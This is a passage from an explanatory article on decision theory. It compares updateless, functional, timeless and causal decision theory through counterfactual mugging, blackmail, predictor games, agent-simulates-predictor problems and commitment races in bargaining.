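Dai leaves the hardest part of step 3 to what he calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". This subroutine has to estimate how other programs would behave if *S* returned something else, so UDT has the same problem with logical counterfactuals as TDT. He also treats expected utility as a placeholder for the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

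### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's original agent chooses an output only for the input she has received, which can cause trouble when she has to coordinate with herself. Suppose someone copies her, shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and gives each copy $10 if they choose different letters from A and B. The policy "A on 1, B on 2" wins. But if she considers input 1 by itself, the better letter depends on what she would do on input 2, and the two cases look alike. In 2010 Dai changed the procedure so that the agent chooses a whole policy.

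Soares and Fallenstein call this policy selection. The agent uses her prior beliefs to evaluate every map from observations to acts, picks the best one, and only then looks up what it prescribes for her actual observation. They argue that she loses nothing by this, because one of the available policies always does what an updating agent would do, and she can choose it whenever updating is best. An updating agent can't always match her choices. They trace the idea back to David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated choosing between overall policies.

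In their example, a researcher tries to blackmail a stock-trading program whose behavior he can perfectly predict. He has a computer virus that would cost both him and the program at least $150 million, and the program can stop it only by sending him $100 million within a day. He hates risk, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the program will pay.

A CDT program that finds the virus running will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A CDT program that selects policies will refuse, because a policy of paying loses $100 million, while a policy of refusing leads the researcher not to release the virus and so loses nothing.

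Policy selection alone doesn't make a CDT program refuse if the researcher makes his forecast from a copy of the program's original code. Nothing the program does after its creation can causally affect that copy, so it sees no advantage in a policy of refusing, and it pays. Soares and Fallenstein add that such a program might pay $49 million to avoid an edit that would make it refuse, because it assumes that the researcher's copy would remain unedited and attract the virus anyway. To refuse, the program also has to recognize that its decision and the copy's are outputs of the same computation, which is the idea behind TDT.

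The same pattern appears in the mugging if the Predictor either examines the agent after someone has built her or makes its forecast earlier from her blueprint:

| Decision rule | Examined after she was built | Forecast from her blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuses | Refuses |
| CDT with policy selection | Pays | Refuses |
| TDT with updating | Refuses | Refuses |
| UDT | Pays | Pays |

### What functional decision theory does with an observation

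Functional decision theory (FDT), TDT's successor, handles observations without updating on them. If *V* is the agent's utility, a CDT agent who has observed *x* chooses the act *a* that maximizes

E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)

while an FDT agent maximizes

E(*V* | do(F(*x*) = *a*))

Here F(*x*) is the node for the output of her decision function on input *x*. She uses her observation only to pick which node to perform surgery on, since each input has its own node. Because she no longer conditions on the observation, the probabilities in the rest of the diagram stay as they were before she looked.

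In the counterfactual mugging, the agent intervenes on the node F(asked), and the coin's probability stays at 50%. Setting the node to "pay" has an expected value of $4,900 and setting it to "refuse" has an expected value of $50, so she pays.

When the agent can see that the box is full, the formula makes her choice independent of what she expected herself to do. An FDT agent treats the Predictor as 99% accurate whatever she sees, so she takes one box even if she had expected to take both.

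Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses whole policies, but they use the simpler formula because they think the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

They illustrate FDT with a smaller case of blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Then refusing costs an average of $900 and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses.

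The agent would refuse only if the blackmailer's error rate were below 0.1%. (The paper says that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. It presumably means 0.11%.)

An FDT agent who receives the blackmail letter knows that the program is already running, but she still refuses to pay $1,000 and loses $1,000,000 as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that even then she wouldn't want to switch to CDT for this one decision. If FDT allowed such exceptions, blackmailers would foresee them and send more letters. As far as they know, an FDT agent never wants to use a different rule on a fair problem.

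### The case for keeping the $100

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects to this kind of advice. Someone who has received a blackmail letter can't choose not to be blackmailed, so Schwarz doesn't see why it matters that people who refuse get fewer letters. It may be good to be the kind of person who refuses, but the victim is deciding what to do now.

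Schwarz also describes a man who is wondering whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather have a miserable life than none. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A man in his position who followed CDT would stay childless and have a better life.

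Let a happy life be worth 100, a miserable one 70, and never existing 0. If his father followed FDT, the son gets 70 by following FDT and 100 by following CDT. Defenders of FDT can reply that this comparison gives both sons an FDT father. If each son's father had followed the same theory as his son, the CDT son would get 0, because he would never have been born. But this reply changes the case. A man who already exists and knows what his father did can fairly say that his existence is no longer at risk.

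The objection is even stronger against paying in the mugging. In the blackmail case, an agent who refuses probably never gets a letter, and in Parfit's desert, a man who would pay probably gets a ride. Those agents usually benefit from their policy in the world they live in. But someone whose coin landed tails gets nothing for her $100, and she knows this when she hands it over. She should refuse under MacAskill's principle that an agent should take the best payoff when every payoff is certain.

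The argument from winnings doesn't help her much either. Among everyone who plays, those who would pay are $4,850 richer on average. But the agent knows that the Predictor has asked her for money, and among the people it asks, those who pay are always $100 poorer.

A defender of paying might compare the $100 to an insurance premium. People don't regret insuring a house that didn't burn down, but they pay the premium before they know whether there will be a fire. The mugger is more like an insurer who asks for the premium at the end of a year without fires, and who would have covered only people willing to pay at that point. Everyone would want such a policy in January, but the dispute is about whether to pay in December.

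The best reply is that refusing makes the agent's conduct depend on whether she thought about muggings beforehand, which seems irrelevant. A TDT agent who can edit her rule will pay today if she happened to think about muggings yesterday, while another with the same values and the same beliefs about the game will refuse because the idea never occurred to her. An updateless agent pays without this foresight. Someone who thinks that refusing is rational has to accept that TDT agents who foresee a mugging will pay to change their rule so that they no longer act rationally.

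Another worry is that for every Predictor who rewards people for being willing to pay, we can imagine one who fines them for it. An updateless agent has to weigh both possibilities by how likely they seemed before anyone asked her for money. If *p* is her prior probability for the mugger in this story, and *p*′ is her prior probability for a Predictor who would fine her *F* dollars for the same willingness, she should pay only if

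*p* × $4,850 > *p*′ × *F*

The story includes no such fines, so *p*′ is zero there. A real agent would have to estimate *p*′, and the theory has no rule for how far back in her life she should go to find her prior.

As with the visible box, she could have a reason to pay even if she updates, because she might be the Predictor's simulation. Paying would gain the real agent $10,000 if she is the simulation and lose $100 if she is not, so a credence of about 1% that she is the simulation is enough to justify paying.

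Finally, the disagreement may be partly about values. Dai describes his agent as caring about how a collection of possible programs runs, and he suggests assuming by default that every mathematical structure physically exists. On that assumption, there is a world where the coin landed heads, and the agent's $100 helps someone very much like her there. Someone who cares only about the world where she is asked to pay will see no benefit in paying.

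### A digit of π instead of a coin

This last defense of paying doesn't work if the Predictor uses arithmetic instead of a coin. In a variant that people were discussing online by the end of 2009, the Predictor calculates a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it gives her $10,000, provided it predicts she would have paid had the digit been odd. At first, she hasn't calculated the digit and has no way to guess it, so she gives each case a probability of 50%. The Predictor then tells her the digit is odd, shows her the proof, and asks for the money.

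Before she learned the digit, a policy of paying was worth $4,900 and a policy of refusing was worth $50, as with the coin. If she could have edited her rule then, she would have made herself pay. So if reflective consistency requires paying when the coin lands tails, it seems to require paying here too.

But there is no possible world in which this digit of π is even, and no mathematical structure in which someone collects the $10,000. To pay, the agent must keep assigning a probability of 50% to a claim she can now prove false. She has to ignore a piece of mathematics when she chooses her policy, even though she needs mathematics to work out what each policy would lead to. The coin version only required her to keep weighing a state of the world that she knew wasn't hers.

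The agent can't ignore all her mathematical knowledge. If she did, she wouldn't know that two working calculators must agree about 678 × 987, or that $4,900 is more than $50. She also shouldn't pay a Predictor who says that it would have given her $10,000 if the first digit of π had been even, because she knew long before the game began that this digit is 3. She has to draw a line somewhere between the first digit of π and a distant one, separating what she may use in choosing a policy from what she must treat as an observation.

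Versions of UDT differ on which facts the agent takes as given, and the proof-based procedure of Soares and Fallenstein includes all provable mathematics. Since the digit is odd, there are proofs that refusing leads to $0 and that paying leads to −$100, but none that paying leads to $10,000, so an agent using this procedure refuses. Before calculating the digit, she would have chosen a different rule, so she is reflectively inconsistent, much as a TDT agent is with the coin.

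With Dai's procedure, the agent pays if the mathematical intuition subroutine still gives the digit even odds, and refuses if the subroutine has taken account of the proof. An agent who stops calculating early will pay in more of these games, but she will also understand less about the consequences of her policy when she chooses it.

In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one writer suggests that an agent should do whatever her creator would have wanted. She should imagine that her creator had enough time and computing power to list the best output for every possible input, and then follow that list. This works for the coin, because no amount of computing power would have told the creator how it would land, so she would have written "pay". But a creator with that much computing power could have calculated the digit, and would have written "refuse". The actual creator, who hadn't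 calculated the digit when she finished the program, would have wanted the agent to pay.

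## Problems in which the simulation works against the agent

An updateless agent avoids the TDT agent's average loss in counterfactual mugging, but both can lose money in some other games because they treat their own choices as linked to computations that other people run.

### A simulated TDT agent, whoever is playing

In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor forecasts the player's choice. The 2012 forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a game in which the Predictor instead simulates a TDT agent, no matter who the player is. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real box B if the simulated agent takes only box B, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both boxes. Box A holds $1,000 as usual, and the player knows all this.

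A TDT player runs the computation that the Predictor simulated. Setting her node to "only box B" fills box B and setting it to "both boxes" empties it, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player can follow this reasoning and conclude that box B is full, but nothing links his own choice to the simulation, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT player does the same, because once she has worked out what the simulated agent does, her own choice is no evidence about what is in box B.

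The difference can be much larger than $1,000. If box A holds $999,000, a TDT player still does best by leaving it, while a CDT player gets $1,999,000.

In a second game from the same post, there are ten numbered boxes and the player may take one. The Predictor has run many simulations to find the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, and has put $1,000,000 there. If several boxes tie, it uses the one with the lowest number. A TDT player's chance of winning is therefore her chance of picking her least likely box, which is at most 10%. She reaches 10% by picking each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and anyone who isn't a TDT agent can work this out and take it.

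With a thousand boxes, her chance of winning falls to 0.1%. If the Predictor can reproduce her random numbers exactly, she never wins, because the money is always in a box she doesn't pick.

### Does TDT lose a fair game?

The post contrasts these games with a plainly unfair one, in which the Predictor leaves box B empty whenever it detects a TDT player. Some commenters think the first game is unfair in the same way, but less obviously. A program for that game would have to contain the complete code of a TDT agent. It gives a TDT player a box whose contents depend on her choice, while other players get a box that is already full and know that they aren't the simulation. One could write a version of the ten-box game against any other decision rule, so losing it seems to reveal little about TDT in particular.

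The first game is arguably fair because the Predictor never examines the player. Box B contains the million no matter who plays, and a player's winnings depend only on which boxes she takes. The post adds that if TDT's defenders complain that the game rewards an inferior theory, they are making the same complaint that two-boxers make about Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky's definition doesn't settle whether the game is decision-determined. Gloria's argument requires each choice to have the same expected payoff for everyone. If we count the simulation's output as part of the circumstances, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 to everyone, so the game is decision-determined and TDT loses it. If we suppose that the simulation's output would change with a TDT player's choice, taking both is worth $1,000 to her and $1,001,000 to a CDT player, so the game isn't decision-determined. A TDT agent has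 to make the second supposition because she uses it to choose, but a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept a fairness test that relies on it.

This is somewhat ironic for TDT. A TDT player who is asked why she isn't as rich as the CDT player has to answer much as Joyce's Rachel did, that the CDT player had an option she never had.

A variant in the comments on *Problematic Problems for TDT* removes the favoritism. The Predictor tosses a coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. A TDT player takes one box and expects $500,000. A CDT player takes both and expects $501,000. (The comment gives $500,500, but he collects the $1,000 however the coin lands.) For any two theories that the Predictor treats this way, the expected payoffs to a player are:

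| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Her theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Her theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Users of a theory that takes one box earn $499,000 more than they would if it took both, whatever the other theory does. As another commenter says, the CDT player has made a mistake, which merely costs them less than it costs the TDT player. This seems a good reason not to judge a rule by whether its users finish ahead of everyone else, since the best result open to one player may be worse than the result open to another.

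This defense of TDT's choice in these games means giving up part of Yudkowsky's claim that nobody with a different decision-type could expect more than Gloria.

A TDT agent might also want to change her decision rule before playing. If the simulated agent starts out in front of the boxes and never gets a chance to edit her rule, the real agent's edit has no link to anything in the simulation. Becoming a CDT agent then gains her $1,000 in the first game and $900,000 on average in the ten-box game. If the Predictor also simulates the day before the first game, the simulated agent would make the same edit and take both boxes. The real agent would get only $1,000, so she keeps her rule.

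### Telling oneself apart from the simulation

A TDT agent could avoid this problem if she found a relevant difference between herself and the simulation. Commenters imagine Alice and Bob, two TDT programs that are identical except for a comment in each program's code that gives its name. The Predictor shows the player the code it simulated, which is Alice's. Alice has to take one box. Bob sees that the simulated program was looking at its own code, while he is looking at someone else's. Because his input differs from the simulation's, he can take both boxes while the simulation takes one.

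If TDT programs can separate themselves this easily, they might stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reply is that the Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetrical. Alice and Bob each see a program that matches their own except for its name. If both summarize what they see this way, they have the same input and reach the same decision. This is plausible, but the program must ignore the right differences, and TDT has no rule for choosing them.

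The trick doesn't help Alice, and it stops working for Bob if the Predictor says that the simulated program runs TDT but doesn't show its code, because Bob might then be the simulation. The post also raises doubt about whether there is a single TDT algorithm. If there isn't, "an agent running TDT" doesn't tell the Predictor what to simulate. Specifying the code removes the ambiguity, but then each version of TDT has its own game in which it does worse than the others.

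### An agent who can calculate the forecast

Knowing more about the Predictor can also hurt an agent. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Gary Drescher proposed a problem called "agent simulates predictor" on a private mailing list in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev published it in May 2011.

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, but the agent has far more computing power than the Predictor. The Predictor can't simulate her. It knows which decision theory she follows and how powerful she is, and reasons about her in general terms. She can simulate the Predictor in full before she chooses. If she follows an updateless theory, and evaluates her acts using everything she can calculate, the game goes like this:

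1. She runs the Predictor's program and learns its forecast.
2. She now treats the forecast as certain, whichever act she considers, because she has calculated it without first settling what she will do.
3. If the forecast is "one box", taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is "both boxes", taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. She takes both either way.
4. The Predictor can work through steps 1 to 3 without simulating her, since her choice is the same whatever she finds.
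5. It forecasts "both boxes" and leaves box B empty.
6. Her simulation correctly shows that the box is empty, and she leaves with $1,000.

The extra computing power left this agent $999,000 worse off, because an agent unable to simulate the Predictor could have relied on the Predictor's record, taken one box and received the million.

A TDT agent has a related problem with her diagram. When she could see that the box was full, she could still recompute its contents because the diagram had an arrow from her computation to the forecast. Here it isn't clear that she should draw that arrow. She has already finished the calculation that outputs the forecast, and supposing a different output seems no better than supposing a different value for 678 × 987. But the Predictor reached its forecast by reasoning about agents like her, and would have reached a different one if such agents took one box.

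*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes the problem precise with programs that search for proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic and the other uses ZFC, a stronger set of axioms for set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, but Peano arithmetic can't even prove that ZFC is consistent. Much like Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, the agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst and takes the first act that it can prove leads to the payoff it is considering.

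In the first case, the agent uses ZFC and searches only for proofs up to a certain length, while the Predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic with no length limit. The agent can quickly prove that it takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does, so it knows that the forecast will match its choice. It finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and, if ZFC is consistent, no proof that another choice yields more. It therefore takes one box, and the Predictor proves this and fills the box.

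In the second case, the agent and the Predictor swap proof methods. The agent now searches Peano arithmetic without a limit, which lets it work out the forecast, and the Predictor uses ZFC with a limit. The Predictor can prove that if it fills box B, the agent will find a proof that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, and that if it leaves box B empty, the best result the agent will prove is $1,000 from taking both. The agent takes both boxes either way, so the Predictor leaves box B empty.

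*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gets the same two results with imaginary devices, called oracles, that answer questions no ordinary program can. The failure therefore isn't just an effect of the limits on proof length.

One commenter on the first post argues that two-boxing may be correct in the second case. The agent can't prove from its axioms that the Predictor's are consistent, so it has no proof that the Predictor is reliable. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove "if I take one box, I get $0" but not "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". A human player in Newcomb's problem can't prove that the Predictor is reliable either, but she has its record as evidence.

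### Choosing a policy before doing the calculation

In the mugging, an updateless agent chooses her policy from her prior beliefs, so she ignores how the coin landed. She might do the same here and adopt a policy of taking one box whatever her simulation shows. If the Predictor could tell this was her policy, she would get the million.

But she has to find the policy by calculation, and the forecast follows from what she knows about the Predictor's program. The more thoroughly she works out where each policy leads, the more likely she is to calculate the forecast along the way, and once she has, two-boxing looks better. A coin toss wouldn't cause this problem, because its result doesn't follow from the rules of the game and she could never learn it by comparing policies.

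| When she settles on a policy | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| After a little thought, trusting a 99% record | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| After calculating that box B is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

So she does better by settling on a policy early, provided the Predictor can foresee that she will. But, as with the digit of π, if she stops early she also keeps the mistakes that more thought would have exposed.

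The agent can't easily treat the forecast as an observation and the rest of her mathematics as background knowledge. She seems to have observed the forecast if she buys it from someone with a bigger computer, but to have reasoned her way to it if she calculates it herself. It would be odd for her choice of boxes to depend on which she did.

### Whose choice comes first

The Predictor in these games has nothing to gain from the agent's choice. Deciding what an agent should do is harder when the other side also has goals and each can predict the other.

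In 2009, Yudkowsky listed the problems he couldn't solve and explained that TDT works only if the other party's behavior is a function of the agent's own choice, as it is for a Predictor or an exact copy. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who can predict her, the agent wants to cooperate only if he will cooperate exactly when he predicts that she will. He wants the same from her, so his choice depends on how her choice depends on his, and so on without end. If the game is symmetrical and both players reason alike, they can end the regress by expecting to reach the same answer. Yudkowsky had no general method for other cases.

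Hofstadter claimed that similar reasoning ability is enough to justify cooperation. LaVictoire (2014) calls this controversial and considers players who have some ability to predict each other. Slepnev's program, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, shows how the regress of mutual prediction can end. Let P be the statement that two such programs both cooperate. If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. Löb's theorem, which also leads an agent to take $5 instead of $10, then implies that P is provable, so the two programs cooperate.

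This works because both players are willing to accept the same outcome. Dividing money is different. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human plays against an updateless agent that can fully simulate him. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human remembers only that his opponent is a very powerful predictor. He writes 9, confident that the agent will foresee his choice, and the agent writes 1.

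| What one player treats as fixed | Other player's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human writes 9 | Agent writes 1 | $9 | $1 |
| The agent writes 5 whatever it foresees | Human writes 5 | $5 | $5 |
| The agent writes 9 whatever it foresees | Human writes 1 | $1 | $9 |

Both players can write their numbers at the same moment, but the human in effect goes first, because the agent calculates his choice and then adapts to it. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent in this way. The agent could refuse to adapt and always write 5, but if the human writes 9 anyway, both get nothing.

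Another of Yudkowsky's unsolved cases came from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish players divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, which leaves all six better off than before. Two of the players with an eighth can then join the four who have nothing and split the pie into sixths again.

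The ten players can keep voting for new divisions forever. In any division, the four players with the largest shares hold at least 40% of the pie between them, and the other six can vote to take it. No division is safe unless some majority can bind itself to reject every later offer, so the result depends on which majority does this first.

### Threats and commitment races

Threats raise the same question of order. In the case of the trading program and the virus, refusing works because the researcher acts only when he is quite sure of being paid. Suppose he instead resolves to release the virus whatever he predicts, in the hope that the program will foresee this and pay. If the virus costs each of them exactly $150 million and the demand is for $100 million, the results in millions of dollars are:

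| | Program always refuses | Program pays if it finds the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher acts only if he expects payment | Program 0, researcher 0 | Program −100, researcher +100 |
| Researcher acts regardless | Program −150, researcher −150 | Program −100, researcher +100 |

The program should pay if the researcher's resolve is fixed first, but if its own policy is fixed first, it should refuse and the researcher should leave it alone. Policy selection doesn't specify which order to assume, so the program needs a prior for how stubborn the researcher is, and how stubborn he chooses to be depends on what he expects of programs like this one.

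*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls agents who judge acts only by their expected consequences both bullies and cowards. Such agents don't hold it against someone if he has limited their options by behaving badly. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they usually give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. They therefore want to make commitments as soon as possible. An agent who studies her opponent first may discover that he has already committed, which gives her a reason to yield. But if both commit before thinking about each other, they may both write 9.

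An early commitment also has no effect on an opponent who can't see it. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one commenter imagines two people who each design an AI. The AIs face single-player tests such as Newcomb's problem, then play one Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their code hidden. Each designer receives her AI's total score. If the designers would defect against each other, they should make their AIs defect too, even if this means adding an exception to a timeless or updateless rule. The commenter dislikes such exceptions but isn't sure how to avoid this one.

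### Ways to limit the damage

In the number game, an agent can make greed unprofitable without refusing every greedy offer. If she thinks $5 each is fair and foresees that the human will write 9, she can write 1 with a probability slightly below 5/9 and write 5 the rest of the time. On average he then gets slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to write 5. This works only if he can foresee her policy. If he sincerely thinks that $7 is his fair share and uses the same kind of policy against her, they will sometimes both get nothing.

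Another suggestion is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each party confirms or withdraws it based on what the others have done. This protects the parties from commitments they made in ignorance, but they have to agree to the procedure first, and the procedure can start a new race over who confirms what.

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different approach called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they began with. For example, a designer might build an agent that cares slightly more about some harmless new goal than about what the designer values, hoping that blackmailers will threaten the new goal instead. The agent makes the same concessions as before, so the change doesn't settle who should give way, but if negotiations fail and a blackmailer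 carries out his threat, he destroys less of what the designer values.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* finds an equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a division problem can have many equilibria. In the number game, there are eleven ways to split exactly $10 in whole dollars, and each is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only her own number. The players still need a reason to choose the same one.
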